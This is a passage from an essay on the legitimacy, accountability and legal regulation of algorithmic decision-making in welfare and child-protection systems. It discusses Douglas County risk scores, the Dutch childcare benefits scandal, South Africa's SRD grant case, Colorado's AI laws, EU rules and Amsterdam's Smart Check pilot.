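Keeping people in charge of decisions protects individual attention, but it can cancel the promised gain in efficiency. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years.

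Teams noted scores that matched their judgment and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless" because the decision had to be yes or no. When a high or low score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score, and no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

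This leaves little room for the score to save time or improve targeting. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and were supposed to look at the score only after their first discussion, so it added a step to their work. Targeting could not improve much either, because it improves only if decisions change.

The caseworkers often had good reasons for disagreeing with the model's scores. The model used past records but not the current report, so it could miss a new injury or a parent's recent relapse. But some staff had not read the training materials, and teams assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the tool didn't use them. Individual attention gave the caseworkers facts that the model lacked, but the researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its own view. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and it can't show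 whether the caseworkers' decisions were better than the scores.

Other evidence is more favourable to scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. The results may differ from Colorado's because the Northampton supervisors received the score alongside the case records, while the Colorado teams saw it after they had formed a view.

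*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found that confirmed maltreatment among investigated children fell by about 1% across 121 US counties after agencies adopted risk-scoring tools. This modest change could mean that children were safer or that investigators made different decisions.

An agency could make scores matter more by requiring staff to follow them. In Colorado, that might have meant ignoring a child with a fresh injury because the family had no history in the records.

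## Legitimacy, accountability and the right to contest a decision

Requiring caseworkers to follow a score takes power from them and gives it to the people who built the model. Whether those people should have that power is a question about legitimacy, which is separate from how well the model predicts. Even if the city's screening system never held a payment by mistake, in group A or group B, the cleaner could still ask what gives the city, or the firm that sold it the software, the right to run such checks.

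### Why good decisions don't confer the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a skilled investor whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but that doesn't entitle the investor to take it over. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar between who may use power, how they must use it, and what ends they may pursue with it. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness are about how people use power, while legitimacy is about who may have it. In their view, much of the writing on automated systems confuses the two, including Wang and colleagues' case against predictive optimisation. They concede that Wang and colleagues treat these three qualities as necessary for legitimacy rather than sufficient.

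People also confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate if the public believes it is. But the public can be wrong, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct was exposed. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people get used to software they depend on, tend to assume it is objective, and often can't see how it works. They still think acceptance is worth measuring, since public disapproval can force an organisation to change.

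Showing that a system is illegitimate doesn't settle whether to switch it off. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, but it was still better for it to enforce the law against murder than not to.

Not every system needs fresh approval. Legislatures already allow banks to lend and employers to hire, and Stone and Mittelstadt assume that such powers remain legitimate. They are concerned with new relationships of power, which arise when an outside firm starts making policy choices or when software changes what an existing decision-maker can do. For example, COMPAS gave its vendor influence over whether US courts detained people before trial. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI raises no new demand for legitimacy when the state was already using coercion. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a change in who holds the power, or in the kind of power, creates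 a new relationship. This seems right for COMPAS, but they don't say how large the change must be, and a new spreadsheet also changes how officials decide.

### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

Stone and Mittelstadt test three theories of what could make a system legitimate if good performance can't. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for the state, and Stone and Mittelstadt expect different ones to suit different systems.

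The simplest source of legitimacy is consent. If the cleaner freely agrees to the screening, the city's power over the cleaner comes from the cleaner's own choice. But consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. Many people don't know that software is assessing them, and even a good explanation may not tell them how the choice of data affects their chances. The lack of alternatives is harder to fix. A defendant can't choose another court, and the cleaner can't apply to another city for the same benefit. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Consent may be enough to justify a film recommendation, but it can't justify most systems whose decisions have serious consequences.

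John Rawls's idea of public reason requires the state to justify its basic rules with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, such as equal political rights, instead of reasons drawn from one religion or philosophy. It doesn't require their actual agreement. Reuben Binns has proposed public reason as a limit on automated decisions, but Rawls meant it for constitutional fundamentals, where citizens share enough beliefs to reach an answer. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automated systems raise much more detailed questions, such as how many defendants a court may wrongly detain to prevent one crime. Reasonable people weigh the effects of prison and of crime differently, so the reasons they share can't settle the threshold. Public reason still rules out holding payments because of an applicant's religion, but the city can't use it to decide whether a missed overpayment is twice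 or four times as bad as a wrongful delay.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and on what terms. Citizens can choose representatives on the basis of clear proposals and challenge what they do, without voting on every system. They also don't have to understand the statistics. Parliaments authorise insurers by setting rules on capital and discrimination, without fixing each customer's premium, and they could likewise set general rules for automated systems and leave technical decisions to experts. A harder problem is that rich and well-connected people have more influence in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect process can still provide some.

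The weak point is the division between general rules and technical decisions. Allegheny County's practice of judging a household by its highest-scoring child can look like a technical detail, but a council's approval of "a tool to identify children at risk" would hardly have authorised it. Democratic authorisation means little unless representatives approve the target, the inputs, the threshold and the action that follows a flag. Even then, they may approve something cruel. Welfare applicants are a minority of voters, and equal influence does not guarantee them a good result.

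### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

The book *Algorithms and Autonomy* starts from the perspective of the people subject to algorithmic decisions. In the chapter *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) propose the Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it is a fair term of cooperation, so they can't reject one merely because it disadvantages them.

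Washington, DC used a tool called IMPACT to find and remove ineffective teachers. The city fired teachers with scores in roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a value-added model, which uses pupils' annual test results to estimate how much the teacher contributed. The American Statistical Association warns that such estimates have large margins of error, even with several years of data, and that most studies attribute only 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. Poverty affects scores too. Fewer teachers received top ratings in a part of the city where 88% of pupils came from low-income families than in the richest part, where nearly a quarter did.

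A teacher could reasonably endorse a principle that schools may dismiss ineffective teachers on sound evidence, even if that teacher lost a job as a result. It is much harder to endorse dismissal based on a noisy estimate that partly reflects whether pupils are hungry or homeless. Rubel and colleagues argue that firing a teacher based on such an estimate wrongs the teacher. They distinguish this wrong from unfairness because the tool's errors might be spread evenly among teachers, though the gap between rich and poor areas suggests that they weren't.

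The test protects individuals from being sacrificed for a better average, a harm that a city could overlook if it only added up errors. However, the test gives little guidance on who may decide, since a private firm with no mandate might produce scores so reliable that every teacher could endorse their use. The test also faces the same difficulty as public reason, because teachers and parents can reasonably disagree about how reliable a score must be before a school fires someone.

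### How automation weakens reasons, participation and review

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that people should settle whether an institution may use a system before they debate whether its errors are fairly distributed. Someone who objects to the police using facial analysis to oppress people won't be satisfied if the technology becomes equally accurate for every race. They add that firms have found it fairly easy to equalise outcomes between groups while ignoring objections to using the system at all.

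Much of Stone and Mittelstadt's account concerns arbitrary decisions, which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman divide into inconsistent ones and ones made for no good reason. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary. The formal rules, reasons and hearings of public offices guard against both faults. These are all matters of how officials use power, as Stone and Mittelstadt would say, but without reasons and hearings, citizens have no good way to find out whether officials have stayed within the power they were given.

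Automation can weaken these protections even when the software only applies existing rules. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, whose argument Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan summarise, points out that programmers can mistranslate a rule, and that when a rule is vague they have to decide what it means, which is making policy without the authority to do so. Software also limits what people can tell the decision-maker. In one US system for allocating home care, an assessor answered no to a question about foot problems because the applicant was an amputee. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to find anyone responsible. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over some twenty years because of faulty accounting software.

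Citron and Ryan Calo later extended the argument to the standing of public agencies. Legislatures hand decisions to agencies largely because agencies are expert and efficient. Those reasons lose their force if officials don't understand their own software and it makes many mistakes. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, lists the protections that Calo and Citron think automation can bypass. People may lose a benefit without a fair procedure or an intelligible reason. An agency can change its policy by updating a model, when it would normally publish a new rule for comment. If the city retrained its model so that irregular hours counted for twice as much, for example, the cleaner would face an unannounced new rule. And if an agency keeps a poor record of how its model reached a result, a court has little to review.

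Abiri proposes that recognised public bodies should set the rules for important systems and explain them in forms people already trust, and that everyone should have access to an impartial review. A private imitation of these procedures isn't enough. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, can improve how Meta moderates speech but can't show why Meta should have the power to moderate it.

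Abiri defines legitimacy as public recognition, a definition that Stone and Mittelstadt criticise. A courteous letter and a well-run hearing might win acceptance for a system that nobody had authorised. The proposals are still worth having because they help people discover mistakes. For the cleaner to contest the hold on the payment, the city has to say that it has stopped the money and why, accept new evidence such as a letter from an employer, and send the case to someone who can overrule the software, all before the rent is due.

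### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the tax authority, which pays in advance and checks later. During the 2010s the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay the allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. It read the law so strictly that parents who couldn't prove they had paid some small part of their own share could lose the whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld that reading until October 2019.

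From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to select claims for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no information about why the model had picked them. Without that information, an official can't give a parent a reason and has little basis for disagreeing with the software. In July 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found that the tax authority had handled nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, partly because the model used whether an applicant was Dutch to assess risk. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

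A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. It had promised each affected parent at least €30,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

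The model only partly caused the scandal. In 2014, officials stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they suspected a single childcare agency, without first examining each family's claim. The harsh repayment rule came from a statute and from the way officials and judges read it. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that hidden reasons make wrongful suspicion harder to challenge, but weaker evidence that human decisions would have been kinder. It also shows the limits of the remedies theorists recommend. An elected parliament had passed the law, and parents had a right to go to court, but for years the court applied the same rule as the officials.

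### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who had too little to live on. It pays R370 a month, and the income limit is R624. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The grants agency checked each applicant against government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asked the applicant's bank how much money had come in that month. The software applied fixed rules, so it didn't need to learn anything from data.

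The bank check counted every deposit. Suppose a woman receives R1,000 from her sister to pass on to their mother. The bank correctly reports R1,000, and the system refuses her the grant although none of the money is hers. The department defended the check as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for finding out an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026). It may well have been accurate about deposits, but the legal test was income. Applicants could appeal only online and couldn't submit new evidence, so the woman couldn't have sent a note from her sister.

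Two civil-society groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court. On 23 January 2025, Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only rule, both automated checks and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional and invalid (Twala, 2025). The government had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. The judge found that the databases were out of date, that the grants agency had itself called the bank check a blunt instrument in its reports, and that the fully automated check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. Under the ruling, "income" means regular money from work, business or investments. The judge also gave the government four months to produce a plan for raising the grant and the income limit.

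Twala accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud, and allowed the application form to keep asking about money from other sources. The ruling didn't condemn automation itself. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley likewise writes, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), that such systems are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The judge gave heavy weight to a finding that the government used the barriers to save money. Officials estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the limit, but budgeted for no more than 10.5 million.

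Nobody has established how many people the checks wrongly excluded. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, but the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so the automated checks can't account for the whole drop. The groups told the High Court that about 35% of eligible applicants were being rejected, a figure from a 2021 research report that the judge recorded but did not adopt. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the groups cited a database error rate of 33% before the appeal court and said that 99% of appeals failed.

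The ruling isn't final. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyers said about 15 million people were on the system and that putting officials in charge would cause "administrative paralysis". They admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone couldn't get help at the agency's offices, and the Treasury's lawyer pointed to self-help kiosks, outreach and call centres. The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant,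 which the government has extended until March 2028.

### The case for automated decisions

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and still think that software is the more legitimate way to decide, because human officials are opaque too. An official who refuses the cleaner can write down a reason, but nobody can check whether it was the real one, and even the official may not know. By contrast, an auditor can rerun the city's software on the same file, change the applicant's hours or nationality, and see whether the result changes, and can do this for 10,000 files in an afternoon.

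Officials are also inconsistent. If one would pass the cleaner's file and a colleague would hold it, the cleaner's rent depends on which of them gets the file. Treating like cases alike is a political value, part of what people mean by equality before the law, and it lets people predict how the state will treat them and plan accordingly. Discretion also gives power to officials whom voters didn't elect. When a council approves a published rule and software applies it exactly, the council arguably has more control over what happens to applicants than it would over fifty officials with their own habits and favourites. Personal hearings can even make treatment less equal because they favour people who are confident and have time, just as property-tax appeals in Cook County mostly helped owners of expensive homes.

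Finally, a slow decision can be as harmful as a wrong one. If South Africa's agency replaced its automated checks with interviews and millions of people had to wait months as a result, the right to a hearing would not help them buy food in the meantime.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the comparison with a lone official. They cite the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that offices have to give reasons precisely because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to error. If so, the opacity of officials is a reason to impose the same duty on software rather than excuse it. People can also inspect code only if the vendor lets them. And consistency is worth much less when the rule is bad. The problem with South Africa's bank check was that it treated every deposit alike.

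The defenders' argument is strongest for simple published rules that use reliable records. It is weaker for a secret model that changes every few months, which gives the council less control than a good manual would.

### What evidence would decide between them

Part of this dispute is factual, and governments could collect the evidence. To measure inconsistency, the city could give the same 200 files to several officials separately and count how often they disagree. It could then change irrelevant details in the files, such as the order of the entries, and see whether the software's results or the officials' decisions change.

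Comparing the mistakes that survive an appeal is more important than comparing first decisions:

people left wrongly refused = wrong refusals × (1 − share who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed).

Suppose software wrongly refuses payments to 100 people, and officials wrongly refuse them to 150 in the same number of cases. If 30% of those wronged by the software appeal and half of them win, 85 people are still without the money they should have had. If 60% of those wronged by officials appeal, perhaps because they have an official's name and telephone number, and 80% of them win, 78 are still without it. The less accurate process then does slightly less harm. With some other appeal rates, the software would do less harm.

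Appeal statistics alone can't show how many refusals were wrong. If a tribunal rejects 99% of appeals, nearly all the original refusals may have been right, or the tribunal may have been unable to consider the evidence that would have shown they were wrong. To find out, a government would have to give a random sample of refused applicants, including people who never appealed, a full hearing with new evidence. It could also randomly assign some offices to automated checks and others to officials, with the same right of appeal, and compare how long corrections took and whether poorer or less literate applicants got them less often.

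If fewer people ended up wrongly refused with software than with officials, including among those least able to complain, the case for returning decisions to officials would be much weaker. It would then rest mainly on the view that people deserve to be heard by another person, which does not depend on error rates.

None of these experiments would show who was entitled to set up the system. To find that out, an investigator would have to read contracts and minutes to see whether elected representatives approved the target, the data and the threshold, and whether the vendor could change them without permission. Such papers can be revealing. The Robodebt cabinet proposal, for example, omitted income averaging.

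## How laws rank the values

Even a council that has properly authorised its screening system can't settle every conflict between values as it likes, because legislators and courts have already settled some of them. They mostly do this in one of three ways. A prohibition rules something out whatever its benefits. A duty to justify allows it if the people responsible can give good enough reasons. A procedural right lets the decision stand but gives the person affected a way to find out about it and challenge it.

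### Prohibitions, duties to justify and procedural rights

The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The city did something similar when it gave group B a stricter threshold to reduce wrongful delays in that group. That would be illegal if A and B were racial groups and the city were hiring. The prohibition ranks equal treatment of individuals above both accuracy and equal error rates, whatever the evidence about results. It therefore applies even where it backfires, and Liang and colleagues showed that keeping group membership out of a model can increase errors for the worse-off group.

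US law imposes a duty to justify rules that look neutral but fall harder on one group, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. The city's original system lets through 80% of applications from A and 60% from B, so B's pass rate is 75% of A's. If the system were a hiring test, that ratio would be evidence of disparate impact, because it is below the 80% threshold in a rule of thumb that federal agencies published in 1978. The employer would then have to justify the test as a business need, and could still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would have worked as well. An employer can therefore put accuracy ahead of equal outcomes only when it can't have both, so it matters how hard engineers look for alternatives.

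European courts apply a similar test, called proportionality, when a government interferes with a right such as privacy. Judges ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure serves it, whether a milder measure would serve it as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm. The city's screening would probably pass the first two steps, since preventing overpayment is a legitimate aim and flagged applications contain errors twice as often as average. Holding the payment might fail the third. If the city could keep paying during the check and recover any overpayment later, it would find the same errors with much less harm to the cleaner. The right takes priority unless the government can justify every step, but judges must still weigh the values themselves in the last one.

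In February 2020 a court in The Hague used this reasoning to set aside the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for possible benefit fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but found that the law didn't balance that aim fairly against privacy, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked.

Procedural rights such as notice, explanation and human review put accountability and contestability first. Legislators who disagree about which outcomes are fair can still agree that people should get a letter and a hearing. But even with these rights, a city could send every applicant a clear letter, offer a careful review, and still delay payments in B far more often than in A.

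### Colorado's first law and the suit against it

Colorado moved from a duty to justify towards procedural rights within two years. In May 2024 it enacted Senate Bill 24-205, which LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) calls the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It covered "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring, housing, lending and health care. Developers of these systems and the deployers who used them would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact every year. The law put non-discrimination first but didn't require equal results, since a deployer could defend unequal results by showing it had taken reasonable care.

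Businesses objected to Colorado's AI Act, Governor Jared Polis had reservations, and the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law violated free speech and equal protection, was too vague, and burdened commerce between states. xAI also argued, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", so making a company change its training data to suit the state would interfere with its speech. That argument fits a chatbot such as xAI's Grok better than a score used to decide whether someone gets a loan.

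The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department's own complaint alleged that the law both compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and other protected characteristics. The charge of authorising discrimination makes more sense given the law's exemption for using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

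Accounts differ on why the state held off enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, while the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. Both may be true. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, so the first law never took effect. Some press reports missed the change, including Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), which still gave the old date on 8 June. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's suit could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave the January date on 20 November.

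### What the replacement kept and dropped

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no separate duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it drops the old law's risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The law firm Davis Polk lists all three among the most controversial parts of the old law.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped, but other discrimination laws still apply |
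| Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Required | Kept, with a limit of 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new law also covers somewhat fewer systems. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the 2024 law covered systems whose output assisted a decision and could alter it, while the new law covers only systems whose output actually affects the outcome.

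The first law would have required deployers to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The biggest change in the second is that it leaves this to rejected applicants. Each receives a letter about one decision, which can't show that a system turns down people in group B twice as often as people in group A. The legislature did keep some pressure on firms. Using software is no defence against a discrimination claim, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a contract that shifts liability for one party's own discrimination onto the other is generally void. A sensible firm would still test its system, but a firm could also choose not to test in order to avoid learning that its system discriminates.

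The procedural rights are fairly demanding as written. A human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Such a review would have helped the Dutch parents whose files went to officials with no idea why the model had picked them. But the words "commercially reasonable" put cost ahead of individual attention when review is expensive, and deployers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 must usually give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

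In Colorado, the cleaner could correct a record that wrongly listed a second job, but not the score of 0.35. The right to correct the record would depend on whether the law covered the screening. The law covers public benefits but excludes technologies used for fraud prevention. The city might claim that exclusion, although its system looks for honest mistakes as well as lies. If the law did apply, the explanation could arrive 30 days after the decision, when the rent might already be overdue.

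### The draft rules and the objections to them

The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and some of them would settle conflicts that the statute leaves open. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August. Under it, a deployer that can't explain how its system influenced an adverse decision would break the law. This puts explanation ahead of accuracy, because a firm with an accurate model that it can't explain would have to find an explanation or stop using the model for such decisions. The firm would have to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, such as a credit score and length of employment, and couldn't just cite "internal standards". A landlord who doubled a deposit because of a risk score would have to disclose the score and the data behind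 it.

A revised draft followed on 6 October. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed some of the changes but objected to much of what remained. The main dispute is about when a system has influenced a decision. The draft presumes influence if the system's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

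The objection has some merit. In Douglas County, also in Colorado, child-welfare teams often formed a view first and then noted a score that agreed with it. But a rejected applicant cannot know what a reviewer was thinking, while the firm can keep notes. The draft lets firms rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The firm therefore bears the uncertainty, and it is better placed to do so than the applicant.

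Crenshaw also objects to naming every source of personal data, including data brokers' sources, and to disclosing final scores, which competitors or fraudsters might use to work out how a model operates. That worry is more convincing for fraud detection than for decisions about a tenant's deposit. The Chamber also wants firms to have at least 12 months after publication to comply. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which Crenshaw says gives firms nothing definite to plan around.

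Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, said at the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

California ranks the same values differently. Its rules don't apply if a person involved in the decision understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business covered by the rules must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. It doesn't have to do so for a hiring or admissions tool that only assesses ability, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Unlike Colorado's statute, California's rules therefore let proof of performance and non-discrimination replace a personal hearing in those cases.

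### Do such laws make systems give false outputs?

The federal government objects to laws like Colorado's first AI law mainly because it believes they sacrifice truth. According to the law firm Proskauer, President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, sets out a process for federal officials to discourage, challenge and perhaps override state AI laws. In the order, Trump argues that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination may force AI models to produce false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. He also asks the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state requirement to alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal on state AI laws had again named Colorado's law, which the state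 had already repealed by then.

The order continued a policy from April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact test as far as the law allows. Workers can still sue under that test because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

The city's scores illustrate the objection. Suppose errors really are twice as common in B as in A, and the city, fearing a lawsuit, adjusts its system until both groups have an average score of 0.3. The adjusted scores would mislead officials into thinking that a typical applicant in B has a 30% chance of an error, when the true figure is 40%.

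Defenders of such laws can reply that Colorado didn't require this. The 2024 law asked for reasonable care against *unlawful* differences, and an employer can lawfully keep a test with unequal results if the job requires it and no better alternative exists. Choosing a fairer model that is just as accurate involves no falsehood. In a 2024 letter, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) asked the US consumer-finance regulator to clarify lenders' need to look for such models. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) cite the letter in their comments on Colorado's rules. Defenders can add that a threshold determines how a score is used, so changing it doesn't change any estimate.

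Their strongest reply is that a rule protecting "truthful outputs" has to specify what the outputs are supposed to predict or measure. The health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Changing the scores to reduce that gap makes them less accurate as forecasts of spending but more accurate as measures of who needs care.

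The federal objection still holds in some cases. If the records are sound and base rates differ, a law that requires equal selection rates does make decisions less accurate. Colorado's first law did not require equal rates, but a cautious firm might have equalised them anyway, because it is easier to check selection rates than to prove reasonable care. The law never took effect, so nobody can say how often that would have happened.

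### The European Union

The EU combines all three devices. Its main privacy law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rule ranks individual attention above efficiency but allows fully automated decisions under these conditions.

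A firm could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. If officials nearly always follow the flag, the city's screening might therefore count as automated even though an official places each hold. The court's later Dun & Bradstreet ruling deals with the explanation people can then demand.

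The AI Act adds outright prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, on practices including certain kinds of social scoring and using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. It allows uses such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but classes them as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and design for human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. Many of these requirements resemble ones that Colorado dropped. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but leaves developers to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce bias. They must document their work in a form that regulators can inspect.

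The Act does rank fairness above privacy in one exception, which lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data. Once they have corrected the bias, privacy takes priority again and they must delete the data.

The duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, credit and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for regulated products. It also proposed letting developers of other AI systems use sensitive data to correct bias.

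## Amsterdam's welfare screening pilot: one system tested against many values

Amsterdam took many of the steps that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems before any law obliged it to. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. Officials assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, tested the model for bias and consulted welfare recipients. They tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it by the end of that year.

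When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results. The accuracy of these figures depends on the city's honesty and care. Lighthouse saw no sign of tampering, but officials couldn't exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, tells the project's history.

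### What Smart Check replaced

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every welfare application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may be waiting for money during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, told the journalists that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

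Officials wanted Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. It was meant to refer fewer people to investigators, who would find problems in a larger share of cases. Officials forecast that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect vulnerable people from debts caused by overpayment, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

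The engineers chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable type of model, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, describes a procedure in which one official checks the flag, a second investigates and a third decides.

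The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people officials had already chosen to investigate. It was trained to predict whether a case was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

### The Participation Council objects

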